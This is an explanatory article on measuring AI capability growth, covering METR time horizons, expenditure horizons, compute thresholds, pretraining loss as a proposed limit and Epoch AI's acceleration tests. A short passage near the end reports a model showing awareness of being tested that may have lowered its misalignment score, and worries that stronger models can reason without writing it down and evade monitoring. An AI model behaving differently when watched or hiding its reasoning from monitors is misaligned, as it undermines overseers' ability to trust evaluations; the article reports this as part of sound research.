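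Witkin also suspects that models were trained on some of the answers. Most of the first set came from a collection in which about a third of the tasks have public solutions, and these probably ended up in training data. Memorized solutions may make a model look more capable than it is, and could exaggerate growth if newer models have memorized more of them than older ones had. Marcus criticizes the graph but praises the care that went into the tasks and notes that most of them were unpublished.

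### The people behind the times

The human times come from a small and unusual group. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. For the 97 software tasks in the original study, it had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Witkin argues that nobody can use three people from the same network to estimate how long software engineers in general take. He adds that METR paid the testers by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly.

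The bonuses worked against that incentive. Anyone who completed a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time for the task, and the fastest person received a bonus of their full hourly rate times that average. On a task that took four hours on average, being the fastest was worth another four hours' pay.

The small number of testers makes the time horizons only slightly less certain, because random errors in different tasks partly cancel out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. It allowed for uncertainty in tasks with few attempts and in tasks that no tester completed, whose times METR had roughly estimated. The horizons' uncertainty intervals became only 14% wider.

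Errors that all go in the same direction are more serious. If METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than typical engineers by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of about 2.3. A measured horizon of 12 hours might really be about 5 hours or 28 hours.

METR leaves failed human attempts out of its average task times, which is one source of such errors. Suppose two people finish a task in three and five hours and a third gives up after eight. METR would record an average of four hours, although the third person's attempt suggests that the task usually takes longer. A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* on a personal blog adds that the human testers had an eight-hour limit, while the models had none. When ErnestScribbler took failed human attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by 28% to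 47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR thought, every model's horizon is also 2.3 times as long, and the number of doublings between two models stays the same. Evidence that METR's testers were slow or unrepresentative therefore casts doubt on the growth rate only if the error differs between short and long tasks.

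There could be such an error, because METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best testers. ErnestScribbler has asked for the data needed to check. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If the testers who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the slower testers would need 32 hours for the longer tasks. The horizon would then have doubled five times in 16 months, or once every 3.2 months, so the bias would make AI progress look slower than it is.

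### Wide intervals near the top

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, but the best models fail few. Lee's article on the difficulty of measuring AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly taking random samples of its groups of tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts at each, and measuring how much the horizon varies. The upper limit was so high because few tasks were longer than 12 hours, so chance results on a handful of them could change the estimated horizon a lot.

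Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, reached about 16 hours in spring 2026. According to Marcus, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that METR's graph could no longer measure it, because it could do nearly all the tasks METR had prepared. Marcus replied that there was plenty of room left at 80% success. Naam gives Mythos's 80% horizon as four hours, and METR had many more tasks of that length. This makes the 80% horizon easier to measure for the best models. It is also closer to what most employers would need.

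METR used the November tasks to address the problem at 50%. But the horizon will outgrow any fixed set of tasks. If it doubles every 3.6 months and a set's longest tasks are four times as long as the current horizon, the horizon will reach them in about seven months.

### Whether the horizon is capability itself

Lewis questions whether hours of human time can measure capability. Human time may rise exponentially with task difficulty, in which case a model that improves in equal steps will keep doubling its time horizon.

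Combination locks are a simple example. Someone who tries a new combination every two seconds needs up to 33 minutes to open a lock with three ten-digit wheels, about five and a half hours for four wheels, and 56 hours for five. If a machine can open locks with one more wheel each year, the time a person would need to open the same locks grows tenfold each year, even though the number of wheels grows steadily.

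Some programming tasks take longer because they involve deeper problems, and others only because they involve more work, such as updating a hundred similar files instead of ten. Human time combines the two, and Marcus considers it a poor measure of how difficult a problem is. METR defends it as a strong predictor of whether a model will succeed. In its 2025 announcement, METR reported that models completed nearly all tasks that took experts under four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that took over about four hours. METR explained that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

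Good predictions show that human time puts tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty for models, but not that each additional hour represents the same increase in capability. METR's own curve uses the logarithm of human time, and regular doubling is a straight line on that scale.

A model's time horizon is not a direct measure of its capability, as two successive versions of Claude show. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one of 719 minutes. If the horizon measured capability directly, Opus 4.6 would be about two and a half times as capable, and its gain of 426 minutes would be more than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Few people who used both models would describe the update that way.

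The formula gives a more believable picture. With the average slope of 0.6, the same two horizons imply these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 90% |
| 293 minutes | 50% | 69% |
| 40 hours | 14% | 26% |

These improvements are large for one update but small compared with the whole history of AI. The step is about 1.3 doublings. At the earlier rate of about 5 ECI points per doubling, that would be 6 or 7 points, roughly a third of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The true difference may be larger or smaller, since the interval for Opus 4.6 extends almost down to the estimate for Opus 4.5.

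### A horizon measured in money

The time horizon also doesn't account for the cost of running the model. If horizons and the cost of a run both triple each year, AI stays equally competitive with people on the longest tasks it can do. If costs rise faster than horizons, the graph still shows progress, but fewer and fewer customers can afford to use AI for those tasks.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this by recalculating horizons with AI spending capped at various levels between 1/4 and 1/32 of the human cost. It fitted one curve for the chance that a model completes a task and another for the chance that a successful run is within budget, then multiplied them. If a model completes 60% of eight-hour tasks and 70% of those successes are within budget, it completes 42% of the tasks within budget, so its 50% horizon under the cap is below eight hours. Redwood Research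 concluded that the improvement in AI has not come from models becoming more expensive relative to human labour.

METR has since proposed a measure that uses money directly. In its July note, it argued that time is a natural measure of human effort but money is better for comparing people and AI. An agent can run as a thousand copies for an hour, and it is unclear whether that counts as one hour or a thousand.

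The new measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which AI and human work buy the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that AI produces more improvement for the same money below this budget, while people produce more above it. The comparison can include wages, the cost of running the AI and the computing used for experiments. The measure suits tasks with no clear end point, where spending more keeps improving the result.

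METR first measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. It estimated that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% reduction in training time. The first horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. A horizon of $0 means that human work achieved more than the agent for the same money at any budget. An agent with a horizon of $3,300 matches human work at that level of spending, where both cut training time by about 1.3%.

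An agent with a horizon of $3,300 could still be very good value on a small budget. It might find the first 1% improvement for $500, a fifth of the human cost, and then find no more, while people continue to find improvements at $2,500 per 1%. METR had seen this pattern in earlier tests, in which agents often did simple, cheap tasks faster than people. The time horizon would not show this pattern, because it counts each task only as a success or a failure.

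These results come from a single contest in which many people had already found the easier improvements, so the same agents might have much higher expenditure horizons on a fresh problem. The measure also depends on prices. If a company halved the price of its agent, the agent's expenditure horizon would usually rise, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

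## Training compute and text prediction as measures

Training compute and pretraining loss can be measured without test tasks, whereas benchmarks and time horizons depend on which tasks the testers choose. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, and pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Lawmakers have used compute to decide which models to regulate. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a basis for shared limits on AI development.

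### Counting operations

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per weight for every token of text. A model that uses 500 billion weights and trains on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or roughly 10²⁶ operations.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ training operations to define the frontier models whose developers have extra safety duties. A count of operations suits a law because the developer can work it out before training starts, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do. The count was also a fair guide to capability while most improvement came from larger models and more text.

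Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that planned laws in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assumed that larger pretraining runs would produce more advanced AI. By then, companies were also getting better results by letting models reason for longer when answering. Training compute doesn't include the computation used for that reasoning, so it is the same whether a model spends a second or an hour on a problem.

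Better algorithms weaken the link further. Suppose researchers learn each year to reach the same capability with a third of the compute. After two years, an equally capable model would take 10²⁶ operations to train instead of 9 × 10²⁶, which moves it from far above the legal threshold to right at it.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer. The models below 10²⁶ include some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms and warns that a threshold of 10²⁶ can miss capable models, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

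Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. It expects this to affect its own models more than most rivals' because it believes it trains more efficiently. If efficiency tripled every year, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress, and lawmakers would then have to cut the threshold again.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. But 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A company's total compute may therefore affect how fast its models improve, even if the size of one training run no longer indicates how good the resulting model is.

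### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss measures what the training achieved rather than what went into it. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and its loss is low when it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came. On a text of N tokens, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over all N tokens

Here xᵢ is the token in position i, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given all the tokens before it. Perplexity is b^L, where b is the base of the logarithm, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

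Suppose a story begins "The kettle" and continues "began to boil loudly". In the table, each word is one token, and the loss is in bits because the logarithms are base 2.

| Next word | Model A's probability | Model A's loss | Model B's probability | Model B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| began | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| to | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| boil | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
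| loudly | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Average | | 2 bits | | 1.5 bits |

Model A has a perplexity of 2², or 4, which means its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Model B, which predicts the text better, has a perplexity of about 2.8. A loss figure means little without the base of the logarithm used. With natural logarithms, model A's loss would be 1.39 instead of 2, but its perplexity would still be 4.

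Confident mistakes greatly increase a model's loss. A model that gives the actual next word a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a loss of 10 bits on that word, and one that gives it a probability of zero has an infinite loss on the whole text.

### Why prediction is compression

Anyone who can predict a text well can also store it in less space. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have model A and agree to use a one-bit code for any word the model gives a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4 and three bits for 1/8. The sender transmits the code for "began". The receiver runs the model to get the same probabilities, looks up the word for that code, and both move on to the next word. The four words take 8 bits with model A and 6 bits with model B, while an ordinary text file uses 160 bits for the same 20 characters.

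A technique called arithmetic coding gets almost the same saving when the probabilities aren't powers of 1/2. Conversely, a compressor that stores a phrase in k bits in effect gives it a probability of 1/2ᵏ. The loss in bits is therefore the size of the compressed text per token, not counting the size of the model itself.

Some researchers regard compression as a mark of intelligence because it depends on finding the patterns behind the data. A model that hasn't memorised the answer has to multiply to reliably predict what follows "37 × 43 =". Working out what a program is for helps a model predict its next line. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence uses a related idea by giving more weight to environments with short descriptions.

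However, loss counts every token equally, and most tokens take little reasoning to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a hard reasoning step, and a new model raises the probability it gives the right token in those cases from 1/8 to 1/2. That is a large improvement in reasoning, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.002 bits, and slightly better prediction of punctuation could lower it just as much.

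### Pachocki's case for loss

In an OpenAI post of 22 November 2026, Pachocki described AI development as building a compressor through pretraining, then drawing out its hidden abilities through prompting and reinforcement learning. He published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's code that it had kept out of their training.

GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could usefully reason step by step, which led OpenAI to develop its reasoning models. Models scoring below 0.8 could do what Pachocki calls transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before a model scoring about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results one after another.

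Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach specified milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. Loss is useful for setting such limits because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it may show that a model is unusually strong before anyone has thought of a test for its new abilities. It also provides a longer record than most benchmarks, because the ones researchers used for GPT-2 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4.

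The text of Pachocki's post doesn't give the base of the logarithm. Losses of 0.99 and 0.76 correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1 with natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning, or 2.0 and 1.7 with base 2. The loss falls by 23% with either base. If both models divide the code into the same tokens, the newer one could compress it into 23% less space than the older one could.

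That figure doesn't mean that the newer model is 23% more capable, and the mathematical results don't show that 0.76 is a threshold for mathematical discovery. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that many things about the models were improving at the same time, so the lower loss may not have caused the jump. Pachocki himself says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The earlier finding that some abilities emerge only below a certain loss supports his general idea, but researchers still have to find each threshold by testing models on tasks, and loss was supposed to make that testing unnecessary.

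Pachocki concedes that perplexity has four limits as a measure. Scores are hard to compare across developers, who use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning. Finally, nobody knows how low it can go.

The unknown floor matters for any claim about rates. Even a perfect predictor loses one bit per toss on a fair coin, and no predictor can know for certain which of several good names a programmer will choose for a variable. The loss is the sum of this unavoidable part and an excess that comes from the model's ignorance. Only the excess can shrink, and its size depends on the floor. With three invented floors, the same published figures give very different pictures:

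| Assumed floor | Excess at 0.99 | Excess at 0.76 | Share of the excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 47% |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 79% |

If the floor is 0.7, the models have already learned most of what can be learned about the code, and a loss of 0.68 is impossible. If the floor is far lower, they still have much to learn. Pachocki expects perplexity to improve more slowly near the floor, with each small gain corresponding to a larger leap in intelligence. Loss measures compressed size in equal units, since saving 0.1 bits per token always saves the same space. But by Pachocki's account, equal reductions in loss don't correspond to equal gains in capability, so loss doesn't provide the interval scale that claims about acceleration need.

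### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objection is to using it as the basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. He compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of many benchmarks:

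| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than the other three models but scores 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

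Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own data, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the AECI. Even when the loss falls, the size of the drop is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. According to 机器之心, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. Fable 5.2 then gained another 4.8 points, while its loss fell by 0.011.

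In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan says that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A model that predicts text very well will be at least fairly capable, but one with a mediocre loss may become far more capable after enough reinforcement learning.

Pachocki had already conceded that loss misses this, and he could reply that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had much the same hidden ability and that OpenAI drew out more of it in the later models. GPT-4.5 might well have beaten o3 if it had received the same training in reasoning. On this view, loss measures what a model could become, which is useful especially for advance warning, but not what it can already do.

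thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 predicted OpenAI's code little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Judged by prediction loss alone, OpenAI made almost no progress from 2023 to 2025, but METR's time horizon grew about 45-fold over roughly the same years.

### What happens when loss becomes a limit

A measure that works while nobody has a reason to distort it may fail once rules depend on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Developers usually want their models to look good on tests, but under a cap on loss, a developer near the limit would want its base model to look worse. Kaplan argues that this would be easy. The developer could change how quickly training adjustments shrink near the end of pretraining, add other training goals alongside predicting the next token, or leave the test data in a format the model hasn't seen. The loss would rise, but the finished model might be just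 as good after reinforcement learning.

Such changes would cost the developer almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a model look worse on a general index of capability is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors would be more likely to notice the lie. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives an extreme example of how a model can be useful despite a high loss. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, however capable the model is.

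Developers could get around the limit without distorting the measure. They could build a smaller base model and give it far more reinforcement learning, or move some of the training in text prediction into the later stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, and if one of them rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training strengthens that behaviour.

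Kaplan offers some early evidence that strong base models are easier to align. In automated tests of four Claude models that went through post-training together, the score for misaligned behaviour fell as the base models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may partly explain its low score. OpenAI worries that stronger base models are harder to monitor because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepts that this happens but thinks the monitoring models can improve too.

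He would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of finished models. These include a general index such as the ECI, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people still are. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check models that the public can't use.

These measures cover much of what loss leaves out, but they bring back the problems of choosing tests and interpreting differences between scores. A general index is also available only after most of the training is over. Loss is better for deciding whether to proceed to the next stage of training, and the index is better for judging the model which that stage produces.

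### Improvement at the same perplexity

Kaplan's examples show that capability can rise without a fall in loss, but a handful of models can't show how fast this usually happens. Ivanov estimated the rate from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. Because their weights are public, he could measure the perplexity of their base models himself. He then fitted a straight-line formula to their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

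ECI = a + b × log-perplexity of the base model + c × release date

The yearly rise among models whose base models predict text equally well, c, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so c was 52% of that rate (interval 35% to 75%). By this estimate, about half of the improvement would have happened even if base models had stopped getting better at prediction.

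If the result also holds for the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve their base models would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over, and points out that even halving the speed might be worthwhile.

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores, but it is based on only 19 models. Restricting the analysis to a single developer's models can change the estimate considerably, though the error range includes 52% each time. The release date also reflects every improvement over those 18 months that doesn't show up in perplexity, so c doesn't measure reinforcement learning alone.

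GPT-4o and o3 came out only about a year apart, but the 22-point rise between them is much larger than Ivanov's estimate of 6.9 points a year would suggest. The AECI and the public ECI aren't directly comparable, but the switch to reasoning models also helps explain the difference. o3 was a reasoning model and GPT-4o was not, whereas every model in Ivanov's sample was already one. His estimate therefore describes steady improvement within one approach to building AI and leaves out the switch to a new approach, which in OpenAI's case raised capability far more quickly than usual.

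### Comparing laboratories

The losses of Claude Fable 5.2 (0.237) and GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) can't be compared directly to judge which model predicts text better, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. According to Faisal, Kaplan advises comparing only the shapes of the two loss curves, not their heights.

Part of the difficulty is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Model A needed 8 bits for "began to boil loudly", or 2 bits for each of four tokens. If another tokenizer splits "loudly" into "loud" and "ly" and the total is still 8 bits, the loss drops to 1.6 bits per token and the perplexity falls from 4 to about 3, although the model predicts the text as well as before. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes, the units computers use to store text. These 20 characters take 20 bytes, so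 the result is 0.4 bits per byte with either tokenizer.

Microsoft was able to compare one of its models directly with one of OpenAI's because the two companies use the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use its sample of code as a test. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base got a log-perplexity of 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, put in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case, and suggested that a wider comparison might need to use bits per byte and would need different test data.

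Bits per byte still depends on a model's training data. A model trained on a lot of code will do well on code, and the same is true of novels, so someone has to choose which text to test models on.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's curve has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did before. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that OpenAI measured perplexity on code and that recent models have trained with more emphasis on code. Part of the steep fall could therefore come from that emphasis rather than from a general improvement in prediction.

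Ivanov's data count somewhat against this. He measured perplexity on web text, on code and on a mix of other material, all of it more recent than the models' training data. The three measurements correlated strongly, and using one instead of another barely changed his result. But he tested open-weight models, and the correlation could be weaker for models from a company that had shifted sharply towards code. thezvi says OpenAI's sample was also fairly small, but doubts that the shape is an artefact.

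The newsletter also mentions that the curve may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits code into fewer tokens, the same predictions give a higher loss per token. That could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it couldn't explain a steep fall two years later. Ord's concern is harder to dismiss, but OpenAI could test it by measuring the same 13 models on ordinary prose. Pachocki himself suggests using general text to compare modern models with GPT-2 and GPT-3, because those two learned from so little code that their skill at predicting it is a poor measure of their general ability.

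## Whether capability growth has accelerated

The steep fall in OpenAI's loss is one of several recent curves that seem to show AI progress speeding up. To establish acceleration, a researcher needs a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in capability, an earlier period for comparison, a rule for deciding which models count, and a test of whether a bent or steepening curve fits the data better than a straight line.

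METR's time horizon usually appears on a logarithmic chart, where every doubling takes up the same height. A straight line on that chart therefore means exponential growth, and the line bends upwards only if the doubling time gets shorter. On an ordinary chart, the same steady doubling curves upwards and looks like acceleration. The ECI resembles a logarithmic scale. At the early rate of about 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, a steady gain of 15 points a year would mean three doublings of the horizon, or eightfold growth, each year. People may therefore describe the same models' progress as either linear or exponential, depending on the scale they use.

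The choice of dates can also change how large the acceleration appears. In Epoch AI's data, the best ECI score was 136.6 on 11 November 2024, 150.3 a year later, and 174 by 11 November 2026. The yearly gain rose from 13.7 points to 23.7, a speed-up of 1.7 times. But Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1, on 18 November 2025. If each year starts a week later, the gains are 16.4 and 20.9 points, and the speed-up is 1.3 times. Fitting a trend to many models makes the result depend less on any one release.

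### Epoch AI's tests for a change of pace

In December 2025, Epoch AI analysed the 17 models that had set a new record on the ECI, from a set of 149 released since December 2021. It compared a straight line through their scores with a line that bends once, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The best-fitting bent line rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

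A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more numbers to adjust. Epoch AI therefore used AIC and BIC, two standard measures of fit that penalise each extra number. The evidence favoured the bend by 13.5 to 1 on AIC and 5.7 to 1 on BIC. The bent line also scored better in 90% (AIC) and about 80% (BIC) of 2,000 randomly redrawn versions of the data. This is decent evidence of acceleration, but 17 data points are too few to estimate its size or date precisely. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

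That date is slightly puzzling because Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models, and the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, just after the interval ends. The estimate is probably early because the two parts of the line had to meet. If the frontier jumped in September 2024 and then climbed faster, a line without a gap has to steepen before the jump to reach the higher level in time.

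The December test also left out the possibility that progress steepened gradually. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight shapes for the trend: a straight line, a line with a possible bend, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five smooth curves. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. Epoch AI judged the shapes by how well they predicted later models. On the ECI, for example, it fitted each shape to the data up to June 2024, measured the errors over the following six months, added the next model and repeated. This is a harder test than fitting past data, because a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict the next model badly.

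Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it tested: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. They showed a jump when reasoning models arrived, after which reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon before testing it, so acceleration on that measure means growth faster than a steady exponential.

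These conclusions held under different rules for choosing models. Epoch AI tried counting only models that set records, counting only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and using the best score available on each day. It also filled in the days between records with a gradual rise, so that releasing small updates more often couldn't make progress look faster.

Several of the smooth curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines on individual measures. The data therefore support a speed-up, but they don't show whether the pace changed once or growth keeps getting faster, and these two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

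On the fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML, a straight line did best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under such tight limits. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically, and progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

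Epoch AI analyzed the index again in September 2026. It found that record scores from reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The 13 reasoning models that set records lay close to a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026. The evidence on this scale pointed to one acceleration followed by nearly two years of steady growth. The trend lines for the two groups also help explain the early date in the December test. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the other in about February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model.

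The highest scores then rose above the trend. For 12 November 2026, the September trend gives 168.0 points, with a 90% interval for the next record from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. GPT-6 Astra, at 169, was already about 3 points above the trend in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Scores this high would be unusual if the old pace still held, and they are less likely to be a quirk of one model because they came from two companies. They may be the start of a second acceleration, but a few months of high scores aren't enough to establish a new growth rate.

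METR's time horizon gives less reason to think that growth sped up again in 2026. After METR updated its tasks in January, *METR Time Horizons*, a post analysing the new estimates, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. At the time, Understanding AI warned that the latest part of the rise might be a statistical artefact, because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The harder tasks METR used in November gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year. That is very fast, but the rate seems to have stayed roughly the same.

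### The case that the tests created the bend

The 2024 acceleration may partly come from a change in the tests. If the ECI underestimates the slopes of the benchmarks released since then, it places the newest models too far apart, and steady progress appears to speed up.

By a rough calculation, this could explain only part of the acceleration. The newer tests are about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones when the fit limits extreme slopes, and about twice as steep when it doesn't. If the true ratio is two and the index uses 1.5, it overstates the distances between recent models by a third. Correcting them would reduce the later pace in Epoch AI's December test from 15.5 points a year to about 12, still well above the earlier 8.3.

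The newer tests also focus more on subjects where reasoning models are strong, so improvement in those subjects counts for more in the index. The models did improve, but a broader set of tests might have shown a smaller change.

METR's measurements could contain a similar distortion, because its original task set combined single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds with multi-step software tasks, where a small gain in reliability matters much more. Suppose a model improves by the same amount every six months, and each improvement doubles the length of the single-step tasks it can handle but quadruples the length of the multi-step tasks. When the model moves from single-step to multi-step tasks, its horizon starts doubling every three months instead of every six, even though the model is still improving at the same rate.

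If both measures moved from simple to multi-step tests at about the same time, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the change in tests could have caused the same error in both.

Some findings fit this explanation. The WeirdML index, built from a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no bend. METR's horizons also grow faster when calculated from only the longer software tasks. Short tasks can also change a model's horizon in ways unrelated to how well it handles long ones. Oddly, changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about a quarter. METR fits one curve to all the tasks, and a perfect record on short tasks makes that curve steeper, so it falls below 50% sooner on long ones.

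The timing doesn't fit as well. In the METR data that Epoch AI analysed, GPT-4 already had a horizon of about five minutes in March 2023, far longer than any single-step task. Epoch AI found the bend in October 2024, when the best horizons were around 20 to 30 minutes. The short tasks would still have had some influence after the horizon passed them, because with METR's typical slope, a model with a five-minute horizon fails about one in eight 30-second tasks. But this influence should have faded gradually, and it's hard to see why it would produce a bend a year and a half later.

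Comparing models released at about the same time also avoids part of the problem. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI, while the best model without reasoning scored 135.2. The two models were released within a week of each other, so a change in the tests from one year to the next can't explain the 7.5-point gap, but a mix of tests that favours reasoning could.

The artefact argument therefore seems to be a better reason to doubt the size of the acceleration than to doubt that it happened. Progress sped up in mathematics, programming and multi-step work, but it is much less certain that it sped up in models' other abilities.

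A simulation could show how much of the bend the method creates. Researchers would simulate models that improve at a constant rate, give them scores on tests with the same slopes, difficulties and gaps as the real ones, and run Epoch AI's calculation on the results. If a bend like the one in 2024 appeared regularly, the real bend would be poor evidence of acceleration. A more direct test would be to give models from every year since 2022 the same set of tasks, covering a wide range of subjects and difficulties. Many old models are still available, especially those with public weights. For the time horizon, the set would need multi-step tasks short enough for the old models to complete some of them, because if those models all scored zero, the results couldn't show how fast they were improving.

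Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace largely to companies spending more on reinforcement learning, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. A company that uses 1% of its computing for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying another chip. Once the share reaches 50%, further growth depends mostly on buying more computers or using them better. METR's November results did not show a slowdown, but one within the following year would still fit the prediction.

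### What METR found inside Anthropic

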